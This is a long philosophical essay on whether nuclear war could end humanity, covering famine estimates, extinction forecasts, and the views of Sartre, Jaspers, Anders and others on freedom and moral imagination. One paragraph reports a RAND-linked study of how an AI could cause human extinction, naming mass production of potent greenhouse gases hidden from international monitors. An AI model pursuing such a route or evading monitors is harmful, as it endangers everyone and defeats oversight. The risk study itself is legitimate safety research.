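Most deaths in a nuclear winter would come from hunger. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues published the fullest estimate so far in *Nature Food*. They used a climate model to work out the weather for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They then used models of crops and fisheries to work out how much food each country would have and how many people it could feed. They estimated that with the least soot, about 250 million people would die of hunger by the end of the second year. The worst war between India and Pakistan would kill more than two billion, and the one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. Many of the dead would be in countries that took no part. The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a "Limited" Nuclear War* reported that over 200 million Americans would starve in one of the wars confined to South Asia.

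These numbers depend on the disputed soot estimates, and they assume that international trade in food stops entirely and that people do little to adapt. Jehn cites later work by Rivers and colleagues, which found that many of the famine deaths, perhaps all, could be prevented if trade continued and people quickly turned to other foods. These could include seaweed, hardier crops planted in new places, and protein from microbes grown in tanks. Nobody has tried such foods on anything like this scale, and Jehn wrote his submission with a group that promotes them. He accepts that the hard part would be keeping countries trading and cooperating after a nuclear war, which researchers have hardly studied. Deaths could also be higher than Xia's group estimated, because farmers would lose fertiliser and pesticides as well as sunlight, and the crop models have not been calibrated for such dim light.

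Xia's worst case still left more than a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people alive after two years. Australia did best, because it grows a great deal of wheat, which the cooler weather there hardly reduced, and New Zealand suffered less than most countries. Both would probably attract refugees, and both would be short of goods they import. Jehn lists studies of how New Zealand would manage without foreign fuel and medicines, and of islands as refuges generally. Life in these places would be poor and dangerous. But humanity would die out only if the harvest, the fishing and the food stores all ran out for every surviving group before the sky cleared, and no published model comes close to showing this.

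### What experts and forecasters expect

Several people have estimated the chance of extinction, though not all for the same scenario. In 2012 Luke Oman, who had worked with Robock on the climate simulations, put the chance that 150 million tonnes of soot would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on a forum about such risks, puts the chance below 1 per cent if the great powers used their entire arsenals.

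Other estimates account for the chance that no such war happens. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. His figure covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse that people survive but never recover from. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave a 0.074 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 0.55 per cent. The organisers counted any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, so these figures slightly overstate the chance that everyone would die.

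These numbers are estimates that can't be checked against any record of past extinctions by war, and a figure like 0.074 per cent looks much more precise than it can be. Still, it is significant that everyone who made them, including one person who believed in severe nuclear winter, thought extinction was much less likely than survival.

This may change with a new scientific panel, which the UN General Assembly created in December 2024 to study the effects of nuclear war, including the radiological effects that the American committee left out. Its report is due in 2027 and will be the first UN study of its kind since 1988, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. One member, Masao Tomonaga, told reporters that he hopes to show through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha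 as deputy chair*. Existing research does not support such a strong claim, and it is a little worrying to hear it from a panel member before the work is done.

### Whether a small chance is enough

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American writer Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that extinction would be so much worse than anything else that people have no right to gamble on it. In his view, once they know that a nuclear war might end the species, they should act as if they knew it would.

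Readers disagreed about how likely Schell thought extinction was. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The end of the future*, his review of Schell's book for the London Review of Books, took him to claim only that a war could conceivably kill everyone. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, read him as claiming a good chance of it. On McMahan's reading, the evidence is enough to support Schell's claim, since nobody has shown that the chance is zero.

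Treating a possibility as a certainty makes a one-in-two chance of extinction no worse than a one-in-a-thousand chance, and so gives no reason to prefer an arsenal of 2,000 warheads to one of 70,000. A more sensible view is that a small chance of a very large loss still matters a great deal. That would be a good reason to avoid nuclear war, but it would not show that people have the power to end humanity.

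This is because most of the uncertainty is about fixed facts, such as how cities burn and how high their smoke rises, although season, targets and luck would make some difference. If the optimists are right about those facts, no war with today's weapons would kill everyone, however often people fought it. Someone who fires a revolver with one loaded chamber in a thousand has the power to kill, though she will probably fail. Someone who presses a button that may not be wired to anything either has that power or lacks it, and does not know which. Nuclear war is more like the button. A cautious person might behave the same way in both cases, but a philosopher who writes that humans *have* acquired a new power is making a claim about the fixed facts.

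Martin's more practical objection was that talk of extinction made people feel helpless, gave them an excuse to do nothing, and left the peace movement unprepared for the repressive governments that might follow a war. He also suspected that white Westerners mistook the destruction of their own societies for the end of the world. In *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"*, Pittock (1984) objected that phrases like "doomsday beliefs" showed little respect for thoughtful people with a variety of views. Even if Martin's suspicions about motives were correct, they don't bear on whether the smoke would block the sun.

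### Collapse without recovery

Another reply is that survivors might never rebuild. Haldane raised this around 1930, and one reader raised it in the discussion under the forum post. Vermeer's team thought the risk of later extinction could be high even if enough people survived a collapse at first, because a small population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

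This is plausible, but there is little evidence either way. The survivors in the Xia group's study would include much of the population of Australia, with its universities, mines and machine shops, and they would know roughly how industrial society worked. But they would have lost most of their trading partners, and earlier generations have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. It seems more likely than not that they would recover within a few centuries, though no one has studied recovery nearly as carefully as the smoke.

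Even a permanent collapse would leave later generations who could keep trying to rebuild. Someone who values humanity for its achievements may consider such a collapse almost as bad as extinction, but someone who cares whether there are people at all will not.

### What the philosophers can still claim

Even if a nuclear war killed billions of people but not everyone, Russell would still be right that neutral countries would not be safe, though the danger to them would come mainly from smoke and hunger rather than radioactive dust. A few leaders could still cause the deaths of most people without asking them. Anders's view that people cannot imagine or feel what their weapons would do would need little change, since five billion deaths are as far beyond anyone's imagination as eight billion.

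If some people would survive a nuclear war, the claims that depend on nobody being left would be false. The war would prevent a great many people from being born, but there would still be later generations. It would also be false that humanity continues only because those who control the bombs choose not to end it. Such claims would have to be about weapons that people could build, such as Szilard's, rather than the ones they have.

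Vermeer's team tested whether an artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. They found no plausible way to do it with nuclear weapons, but they did find one with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. They think a few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet too hot to live on. Factories can already produce such gases in bulk. This could not happen as a side effect of war, because whoever tried it would have to want everyone dead and hide the work from international monitors until it was too late to stop.

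## The power to end humanity as a test of freedom

Camus and Sartre drew conclusions about human freedom from the atomic bomb within weeks of Hiroshima, when nobody could estimate how many people a nuclear war would kill. Bousquet thinks the bomb interested them mainly as a sign that humanity had crossed a threshold, even if no weapons yet existed that could kill everyone. Their claims are therefore best read as conditional. If people can end humanity, then human freedom has changed. A reader who doubts that today's arsenals could kill everyone can still ask whether that conclusion follows from the premise.

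Camus claimed less than Sartre. *Le souffle d'Hiroshima* (Wattel, 2024), a history of how French writers and scientists responded to the bomb, reports that newspapers of the left and the right praised the discovery and only Camus's editorial in *Combat* condemned it. In *Peace, the only combat*, Camus (1945) found the celebrations indecent. He wrote that he would be glad if the bomb made Japan surrender, but the only conclusion he would draw from the news was that the world needed a real international organisation, in which great powers had no more rights than small ones and no single state could decide on war. He wanted all peoples to demand that their governments "choose definitively between hell and reason". In Camus's version, governments make the choice and everyone else can press them to make it well, but people do not make it just by staying alive.

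### From suicide to consent

Sartre's article "La fin de la guerre" ("The End of the War") appeared on 1 October 1945, in small type near the back of the first issue of *Les Temps modernes*, the journal he had just launched. He feared an "absurd end" that would come before people had found out whether they could overcome their conflicts. He wrote that a bomb that had killed a hundred thousand people might soon kill millions, and that everything seems futile when one thinks of it.

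Sartre then argued that the same danger made people freer. Until 1945, in Bousquet's translation, humanity had been pursuing a life that came to it "from who knows where". Nobody had decided that the species should exist or been able to decide that it should stop. Once humanity has the means to kill itself, it can also refuse to use them, so "every day, every minute, it will need to consent to living". He called this a purer freedom. Other species simply live, but a community that has to agree to its own survival is in a sense no longer part of nature, and so he wrote that the death of man was following the death of God.

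The argument depends on a premise that the article leaves undefended, that anyone who could do something and refrains has chosen to refrain. Sartre had defended this for individuals in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), where he argued that a conscripted man deserves the war he fights in because he could always have escaped it by desertion or suicide. In 1945 he applied the same reasoning to the species, arguing that humanity chooses to go on by not killing itself, just as a person chooses his life by not killing himself.

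Simone Debout, whom Wattel quotes, complained that Sartre had parried a possible catastrophe with philosophy. This seems fair as a comment on his tone, since he makes the threat sound almost like a rise in humanity's status. He was also less sure of the facts than the article suggests. Sartre (1946), in *The Time of the Assassins*, wrote that he did not believe in the end of the world, and perhaps not even in the coming war. He now worried that other people believed in war too readily, as they believed in palm-reading, because, he thought, it "releases them from forging their own destiny". This fits his argument of the year before. If people choose whether to survive, then treating war as fate is a way of avoiding the choice, which Sartre called bad faith.

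Sartre's claim that the weapon made survival a matter of humanity's choice for the first time is harder to defend. Earlier generations could have refused to have children, as in Sidgwick's example, so on Sartre's own premise they too had consented to human survival. Their consent was arguably more real than the kind he described, because a great many people took part in it, though many women had little say. If anything, the weapon took most of humanity out of the decision.

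### Jaspers's argument for an inner change

Sartre did not explain what people would have to do differently, but Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist turned philosopher, wrote a book about it, *The Future of Mankind* (1958). He began with deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. He granted that it worked for a time, because governments are afraid and want to survive. But he expected that miscalculation, desperation or a suicidal impulse would eventually make deterrence fail unless people abolished war.

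Jaspers gave no figures, but a simple calculation shows why this is plausible. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Over 500 years it is below 1 per cent. The absence of such a war since 1945 is consistent with this rate, which gives a better than 40 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never falls, and Jaspers would have denied that deterrence alone could lower it enough.

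To abolish war, states would have to reach agreements and build institutions to uphold them. Jaspers considered this an idle hope as long as people kept the same moral aims. He thought individuals had to change first, and that this change could "only be the prerequisite of a new politics". No government could bring it about as a policy, because people had to make it freely.

Jaspers wanted people to change how they think. He distinguished reason from what he called the mere intellect, which scientists use to master nature and strategists use to calculate. The intellect holds people and things at a distance, "where the thought no longer involves the thinker". A planner who compares the 40 million deaths she expects from one attack with the figure for another is using the intellect, and may make no mistake. If she also used reason, Jaspers thought, she would ask what she is taking part in and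 what she would have to answer for. He thought everyone had this capacity, though it was buried in most people. He wanted them to keep calculating, but to make calculation serve reason. He counted on fear of the bomb to start the change, and he refused to accept totalitarian rule for the sake of safety.

The weakest step in Jaspers's argument is the claim that individuals must change before institutions can work. He may be right that nobody can rely on a treaty that its signatories would break as soon as it suited them. But laws and habits can also change people, and a working agreement might produce the trust that he thought had to come first. To show that inner change must come first, he would have to rule this out, and it isn't obvious how he could.

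Bousquet objects mainly to other parts of the argument. One objection is that Jaspers, like the other nuclear existentialists, treats the bomb as a necessary stage in humanity's moral progress. Nietzsche and two world wars had made it hard to believe that history was leading to something better. In Bousquet's view, these philosophers revived that belief by presenting the bomb as the trial in which humanity would either mature or perish. He admits that Jaspers never quite says this. But Jaspers did write that history, once dispersed and unconscious, had become "one global, conscious process of mankind", and that under the pressure of the danger "man can rise to his highest potentialities".

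Jaspers's best answer to Bousquet's objection is that he promised nothing. He insisted that the future was open and described human beings as "always in a state of transition". Even after complete disarmament, he thought, each generation would have to meet the danger again. His history has no destination, so nothing in it can be a necessary stage. His argument from deterrence to inner change also doesn't depend on the book's hopeful remarks about human potential. Bousquet's objection therefore applies more to the book's mood than to its reasoning. A better target is the book's claim, quoted by Zala (2023) in *No one around to shut the dead eyes of the human race*, that either all mankind will perish or its moral and political condition will change. Neither has happened in 81 years, although Jaspers would have said that people had only postponed the outcome.

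Bousquet also objects that Jaspers does not explain how changed individuals would change institutions. Jaspers relies on people transforming themselves one by one, and hopes that this will add up to a political revolution. Bousquet suspects that a citizen who fully grasps the danger but can do nothing about it is as likely to become fatalistic as free. He adds that the philosophers' efforts during the Cold War did not have the large effects they hoped for.

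Part of this objection can be answered. Jaspers wrote that a few people would begin and set off a "wave" of rational will that would convert the many. In *Bertrand Russell and Karl Jaspers on Nuclear Weapons*, Stephen Leach (2024) interprets him as ending, like Russell, by encouraging a popular demand for disarmament. This is at least the start of a mechanism, since elected governments sometimes give in to popular demands. Jaspers could also reply that he called inner change a prerequisite for new politics, which doesn't imply that it would be enough.

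This reply is only partly convincing, because the image of a wave describes how an attitude spreads but not how it becomes a treaty. The image also fits badly with Jaspers's view of the Soviet Union as a totalitarian state that denied its people freedom. If he was right, popular demand could sway the American government but hardly the Soviet government, which had the other large arsenal.

Jaspers's book probably did change one influential reader, the American political theorist Hans Morgenthau. In the 1950s Morgenthau had argued for American nuclear armament and considered how to fight a limited nuclear war, but by the following decade he was calling for world government. His 1961 review of Jaspers was full of admiration, and Bousquet reports William Scheuerman's judgement that reading Jaspers probably had a decisive influence on him. Morgenthau's change of view did not bring world government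 noticeably closer. He himself doubted that an act of will could accomplish the change, and expected a "new man" to create himself only step by step, as he came to understand his situation.

### Sartre and Aron on responsibility

Raymond Aron, a sociologist and political writer, had been Sartre's friend since their school days and encouraged him to take up the philosophy that led to existentialism. They later fell out over politics. Zala uses the two men to contrast individual refusal with political responsibility. Sartre wanted people to reject the habits and expectations that made the arms race seem normal, and he campaigned for nuclear disarmament. Aron did not oppose disarmament in principle, but he doubted that states could check whether others had really disarmed. He hoped instead that rival governments could come to share rules.

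Some of these rules concerned deterrence. If each side could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither would gain by striking first. But this works only if both sides understand deterrence in roughly the same way. A government that sees its rival building defences and accurate missiles may conclude that the rival expects to survive a war, and may attack before it loses the chance. Keeping the peace therefore also requires governments to learn to show restraint and to recognise it in others. Aron also described, as early as 1958, a taboo against using nuclear weapons. He compared the weapons to gold reserves, which back a currency while buried in the ground.

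Aron's position is an alternative to both Jaspers's and Sartre's. The governments that learned these rules needed fear, fairly good information and an interest in surviving, but not a moral conversion. Jaspers would have answered that he had already allowed for the postponement Aron was describing, and Aron admitted that the order was fragile. He was writing in 1962, when there were only about fifteen years of evidence for peace through fear.

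Zala's strongest criticism of Sartre is that his idea of freedom gives little guidance to someone who has to decide. Zala imagines a leader who trusts her own judgement but not her successor's. If she keeps the weapons and says that the international system leaves her no alternative, she is in bad faith, because she could disarm. But if she disarms without considering that an enemy might then attack her defenceless country, she is also in bad faith. Sartre would tell her that the choice is hers and that she cannot escape it, but not how to make it.

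Awareness of freedom also does not reliably lead to restraint. Zala thinks that President Kennedy took his responsibility completely seriously during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, yet came dangerously close to ordering a strike that would very likely have led to a massive nuclear exchange. Zala also cites surveys showing that a significant share of the public in several nuclear-armed countries would approve of nuclear attacks, even on civilians. If more people took the decision seriously as their own, some of them would choose to use the bomb. Jaspers has a partial defence, because what he calls reason includes a moral demand as well as an awareness of being free. He could say that a person who approves of such an attack has not yet changed in the way he meant.

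Aron's approach can obscure Sartre's valid point that people made the rules that limit nuclear war, and that the same rules allow a small number of states to go on threatening everyone else. Zala ends by taking his questions from Sartre and most of his answers from Aron. This is sensible advice to governments, but it largely gives up the claim that the bomb revealed a new kind of freedom. It leaves a hard political problem in which choices matter a great deal, which Aron recognized without existentialism.

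### Starting from other people's deaths

Bousquet proposes a more radical change of starting point, taken from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who had studied Heidegger closely. Levinas thought that Western philosophy had put the self before other people and freedom before justice. Sartre had written that people are condemned to be free. Levinas replied that existence is "judged and invested as a freedom", roughly meaning that other people's claims on us come before our freedom and give it its purpose.

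Levinas argued similarly about death. Heidegger had begun with a person facing his own death, but Levinas argued that nobody experiences his own death, since he is no longer there when it comes. We first learn what death is when others die. Levinas concluded that we should be guided by fear for others, including our enemies, and that each of us has a responsibility for their deaths that we can't hand over to anybody else.

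Levinas wrote very little about nuclear weapons, so the application of his ideas to them is mostly Bousquet's. It is an important improvement on Sartre, who described the end of humanity as a suicide and asked whether humanity would choose to live. From Levinas's starting point, the end of humanity would be the killing of other people, as the word "omnicide" implies. His approach also gives people a reason to care about the bomb even if they have no control over it and don't think their own lives would lose their meaning if nobody remembered them.

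But Bousquet's complaint about Jaspers applies here too. A responsibility that falls on each person separately still has to lead to a law, a treaty or someone's refusal to carry out an order, and Levinas says no more than Jaspers about how that would happen. Because the responsibility has no limit, it is also hard to divide up. A president who can launch missiles and a farmer who cannot would both have unlimited responsibility. Levinas also begins with the face of another person, whom one can meet, but later generations do not exist yet and never will if humanity ends. His account explains very well why it would be wrong to kill everyone alive, but it would need more work to explain why it would be wrong to prevent later generations from existing.

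### Whether anyone is asked

The opening of Sartre's 1945 article makes it hard to see how most people could be choosing. In *The Aftermath of War*, an English edition of his essays from the period, Sartre describes Paris on 20 August. People have been told to put out flags but have not done so. The war is over because "certain men in their offices" have decided it is, and one of them has announced it at a microphone. Later in the five-page article, Sartre describes humanity as consenting to its own life every minute.

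Sartre's later pieces have the same difficulty. In 1946 he imagined technicians in Washington and Texas preparing the mass graves of Baku and Leningrad without seeing them. Sartre (1949) distinguished two futures that a community has at once. One consists of its own projects, such as reforms or a long novel that an author is about to finish. The other is a future as destiny, which other people's actions impose on the community and which it may be unable to avoid. His example was the threat of a war that might draw the community in. He seems to have seen clearly that nuclear war would be this second kind of future for most communities.

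In 1965 an interviewer asked the novelist Jean Giono about his silence on the bomb. Giono said that its use did not depend on him and that he could only accept it. Sartre would have called this bad faith, because he held that people choose even in situations they did not make. The National WWII Museum's *Freedom, Resistance, and Responsibility* recounts his claim that the French had never been so free as under the German occupation. During the occupation, though, each person could do something that mattered, even if it was only refusing to give the police a name. People living under the threat of the bomb can vote, protest or decline to work on weapons. Giono could have done some of this, and he is responsible for not trying.

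But that makes him responsible only for his own conduct, which is much less than Sartre claimed. Even if every person chooses how to respond to the bomb, it doesn't follow that humanity chooses to survive. People can consent only to what they can refuse, and Giono was right that he could neither launch the missiles nor stop someone else from launching them. Sartre's daily choice is real only if somebody can make it for humanity, or if the people who are never asked have some power over those who can.

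## Why people fail to grasp a power they have

Unlike Giono, a president with nuclear weapons can launch the missiles or refuse to. The philosopher Günther Anders doubted that even a president would understand what that choice meant. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he called the people who control the bomb "fundamentally incompetent", but added that this was not their fault, since everyone else was incompetent too. He argued that people had learned to make things whose effects they could not imagine, feel or answer for. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan of Greek myth who gave humans fire. He called the resulting failure to grasp that people can end humanity apocalypse blindness.

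Anders (1902–1992) was the son of William Stern, a German psychologist whom the Nazis drove out of his post. He studied under Husserl and Heidegger, married Hannah Arendt, whom he later divorced, and left Germany in 1933 for Paris and then the United States. Bousquet notes that Anders did not consider himself an existentialist and was scathing about the French existentialists, although he shared their concern with freedom.

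His main book, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (Anders 1956), contains essays on machines, radio and television, Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, and the bomb. The University of Minnesota Press announced the first English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, for December 2025, according to Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human*. Until then, English readers had to rely mainly on shorter pieces such as *Reflections on the H Bomb*, a condensed version of the essay on the bomb, which the American magazine *Dissent* printed in spring 1956.

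Anders warned his readers that he exaggerated on purpose. He argued that some things stay invisible until someone enlarges them, as a microscope does. This is a fair defence of his style, but the exaggeration makes his claims hard to test, because readers have to guess how much of each claim he would defend without it.

### Titans and dwarfs

Anders divided history into three periods according to what was true of death in each. In the first, all men are mortal. In the second, all men are exterminable; this period reached its extreme in the death camps, where nobody was left to die naturally. In the third, mankind as a whole is exterminable. Killers in the second period can reach anybody, but somebody survives, if only the killers, while in the third there could be no survivors at all.

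The power to reduce everything to nothing had once seemed to belong to God. Anders called people the first Titans because they could now inflict absolute destruction on one another. He also called them the first dwarfs because the weapon that gave them this power threatened them all, making them mortal as a group as well as individually and "granted survival only until further orders". His "we" covers everyone, which hides how few people could order such destruction, but he thought those few were as exposed as everyone else and understood as little.

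### How the gap works

In the book, Anders describes the gap as people's growing failure to keep pace with their own products. He finds similar gaps between making and imagining, doing and feeling, and knowledge and conscience. In each, one ability lags behind the other.

He gives two reasons for this. First, each ability has its own limit. People can plan and carry out the destruction of a city, but they can imagine only a vague picture of smoke, blood and rubble, and they can feel even less. Second, some limits stretch more easily than others. People can extend what they make and calculate almost at will, but they can extend their imagination much less and their feelings hardly at all. The gap therefore widens with every technical advance, even if nobody becomes more callous.

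This matters because imagination and feeling help restrain people. As Anders put it in the *Commandments*, "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." A person about to kill normally hesitates because he can picture the victim and dreads the remorse. If the deed is too large to picture, he has less to make him hesitate.

The proposed mechanism only partly supports the maxim. If feeling has a ceiling, someone who kills 100,000 people will feel no more reluctance than someone who kills ten. But Anders claims that reluctance declines as the number of victims grows, so that people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred and none about bombing a city. A ceiling would explain why people feel no extra reluctance about the largest crimes, but not why they would find those crimes easier than small ones.

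Anders considered the objection that he had merely rediscovered the difference between abstract thought and perception. He replied that destroying a city is not abstract thought, and that the imagining people fail to do is not perception. He also denied that the gap is a defect in itself, because it would probably be useless, or even harmful, for a creature to feel as much as it can do. He thought the gap becomes a problem when the abilities differ so much that they no longer deal with the same object. His example is an airman who, when an interviewer asked what he had been thinking about on his bombing flight, said he kept thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

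### One murder and a bombed city

Anders argues that larger killings are easier. He thinks most of his readers, for example, would sooner shake hands with someone who dropped a bomb on countless people than with a murderer. He explains that people can't take in so many deaths. They can mourn one victim and repent one murder, but not a million. An individual murderer can therefore still respond to his crime in a human way, which is why Anders calls a single murder a relatively human action. He doesn't mean that it is less wrong, since he holds that each death is unique and that deaths can't really be added up.

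The two cases differ in more than the number of dead. People would also shake hands with a pilot who bombed a farmhouse on orders and killed one farmer, but not with a civilian who poisoned a city's water supply. They seem to respond to the uniform, the orders and the distance at least as much as to the number. Anders himself gave the division of labour as part of the explanation, since each participant sees only his own small step.

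Anders's claim that nobody can repent more than one killing is also hard to reconcile with the case of Claude Eatherly, a man he admired. Eatherly was an American pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission and later attempted suicide several times. Anders began writing to him in 1959 and, as Bousquet recounts, told him that his guilt was a sign of moral health, not mental illness. Perhaps people can extend the limit on repentance, as Anders hoped. Or perhaps repentance is directed at one's own act, which is a single thing however many people it kills, and so doesn't require mourning each victim.

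### Other causes of apocalypse blindness

Anders also blamed the belief in progress. Narrow feelings can't be the whole explanation, because they are presumably as old as the species, yet he thought earlier generations would have been better prepared. People who expected a Last Judgement, with hell as a real possibility, knew how to fear an end. From the eighteenth century onwards, educated Europeans learned to see history as endless improvement, in which anything bad had just not become better yet. They couldn't conceive of a bad end, because they didn't believe that anything was truly bad or that history would end. Anders thought this attitude had outlived the belief, so that even people who no longer trusted in progress still assumed there would always be a future.

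He also blamed powerlessness. He thought people stop seeing what they are not allowed to influence, and summed this up as "what I can't do is no concern of mine". In the *Commandments* he says that governments treat the bomb as a matter for politicians and soldiers. The citizen who is not permitted to meddle soon concludes that he doesn't need to, and is spared the fear because some other department is dealing with it.

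This is probably the most convincing of his explanations, and it fits Giono's remark that the bomb did not depend on him. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that rank makes no difference. If powerlessness causes blindness, the people who control the weapons should be less blind than others. Kennedy's behaviour in 1962 suggests that some of them are, at least on Zala's account of how seriously Kennedy took his responsibility.

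Some of the blindness may also have been reasonable doubt. Anders asserted in 1956 that all experts agreed the bombs already in store were enough to end the world. In fact, experts disagreed, and later evidence on fallout and famine suggests that people who expected some survivors were not overlooking anything. Anders's diagnosis of blindness to extinction depends on his being right about the bombs, unlike what he wrote about the difficulty of taking in mass death.

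### Training the moral imagination

Anders's remedy was to train the imagination until it caught up with what people could do. He called the exercises "moral stretching". A person takes something he has failed to imagine, recites it to himself, and tries to make himself feel a response. Anders said he could describe only this first moment. He admitted this sounded like mysticism, but pointed out that mystics try to reach something beyond the world, whereas he wanted people to reach an object they had built themselves.

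The exercises were also meant to extend people's sense of time. What people do now can already affect whoever lives in the year 2500, though that year seems to most of them too remote to concern them. He summed this up in a proverb from Molussia, a country he had invented: greet the unborn as your neighbours.

He admitted that he did not know whether any of this would work. If human feeling turned out to be rigid, he thought, the situation would be hopeless, but a moralist still had to try, because only trying could settle the question. But he gives no way to tell whether the exercises have succeeded, and someone who had merely upset himself might easily think they had.

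The deeper disagreement is over whether responsibility requires feeling on this scale, as Anders thought. A public health official who chooses between two vaccination programmes doesn't have to grieve for every child, and would probably decide worse if she tried. She relies on numbers and on rules adopted beforehand. A government could refuse to use its bombs on the same basis. Anders's best reply would be that people aren't motivated by numbers unless they feel something about what is being counted. Psychologists can partly test this claim.

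### What experiments show about large numbers

Research on numbed compassion began in earnest in the 1990s, and nearly all of it has studied people asked to help, not people asked to harm. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked volunteers how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 lives for one that threatened 290,000. Each life saved from the larger disease counted for about an eleventh as much.

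These volunteers were apparently judging by the proportion saved. That fits Anders's general view that people fail to grasp large numbers, but it does not obviously support apocalypse blindness. Extinction kills 100 per cent of humanity, so someone who judges by proportions ought to find it the worst disaster.

The best-known experiment compared one victim with many. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, who reported it in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), paid volunteers five dollars to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to give some of the money to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of hungry people. Rokia had a name, a face and a story as well as being only one person, so the experiment tested vividness along with number. The difference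 in donations resembles the decline that Anders described, but vividness may explain some of it.

Later work has made the effect look much weaker. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, combined 41 tests and found an average correlation of only 0.05, which means that identifying a victim accounted for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in helping. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated parts of the 2007 study with about a thousand people and found practically no effect, though the repetition was not exact because the donations were hypothetical. Maier and his colleagues suggested that people may be insensitive to the number of victims, which would explain the plateau but not the decline.

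Other experiments did find a decline, but not always for Anders's reason. In *Escaping Affect*, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) told volunteers about either one or eight child refugees from Darfur. Volunteers felt less for the eight than for the one only if they expected to be asked for money. People who expected compassion to cost them money seem to have suppressed it, which is different from being unable to feel it. Anders had noticed something similar when he wrote that some people cry "I know, I know!" so that they will not have to know any more.

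The 2007 study also bears on Anders's remedy. Small and her colleagues taught some volunteers about the bias before asking for a donation. The lesson made their giving more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia and no more to the statistical victims. This would be discouraging for Anders, whose exercises begin by making people aware of their limits. But a short lesson is very different from the repeated exercises he had in mind, and the 2023 replication found no effect of the lesson either.

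All these studies concern bystanders who could help strangers with little sacrifice. No experiment has tested whether people find it easier to kill many than to kill one, which is the part of Anders's claim that matters most for the bomb. Studies of how people respond to a few children, or even to 290,000 patients, also do not show how they respond to the death of everyone, themselves included. The evidence modestly supports the view that feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of people affected, but it does not settle whether feeling shrinks as that number rises.

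### Fear as a remedy

Anders, Jaspers and perhaps Morgenthau thought that people feared the bomb too little and that writers should frighten them into preventing the catastrophe. This idea is called salutary fear. Jaspers wanted fear to grow until it became an "overpowering force", and thought it could be creative, because a frightened person might realise that the outcome depended partly on him. Morgenthau never openly recommended frightening people, but Bousquet cites Alison McQueen's argument that he wrote about nuclear death to shake readers out of their complacency.

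Anders, the bluntest of the three, called his time the age of inability to fear in his *Commandments*, rejecting the fashionable idea that it was an age of fear. He complained that intellectuals talked about anxiety all the time, yet he found less of it than an outbreak of flu would cause. He told each reader to have "the courage to be afraid", and elsewhere he changed the biblical commandment to love one's neighbour as oneself into an instruction to frighten one's neighbour as oneself.

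Bousquet points out that this set Jaspers and Anders apart from other critics of the bomb. Russell called for the conquest of fear because he thought fear degraded people and led them away from reason. His position is closer to theirs than it sounds, since he plainly wanted his listeners to be alarmed by the facts, and few people can have found *Man's Peril* reassuring. But he seems to have thought people should get past their alarm before deciding what to do, while Jaspers and Anders wanted them to keep it.

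A more serious problem is that deterrence also depends on fear. Governments already say that the terror of nuclear war keeps everyone alive. A more frightened public might conclude that they are right and ask for more missiles. Anders partly answered this in *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962), where he asked for a "loving" fear, felt for the world and later generations as well as oneself. Fear for other people, including those on the enemy's side, doesn't support a threat to kill them. But a writer who tries to frighten readers can't choose which kind of fear they will feel.

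Fear can also lead to the fatalism that Bousquet suspected, or to a refusal to think about the danger at all. Anders had seen people try to feel an adequate fear, fail, and go back to everyday life ashamed, irritated or even relieved. He took this as proof that they needed more practice, but it could equally be a reason to ask something else of them.

### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy accepted much of Anders's diagnosis, but he argued in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) that people know about the great dangers and don't believe what they know. As long as a catastrophe is only one possibility among many, it doesn't seem real enough to act on. After it has happened, people find it normal that it was possible. He therefore thought that more information wouldn't help.

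Dupuy therefore proposed that people think of the catastrophe as fated, imagine that it has already happened, and look back at the present to ask what they ought to have done. He was fond of a story by Anders in which Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, dresses in mourning and tells the crowd that he is grieving for them because they will die tomorrow. Moved by his grief, some of them help him build the ark.

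The paradox is that a prophecy of a fated catastrophe proves false if it moves people to prevent it. If the catastrophe really is fated, nothing can prevent it and there is no point in trying. If people believe the prophet and do prevent it, it was never going to happen and the prophet was wrong.

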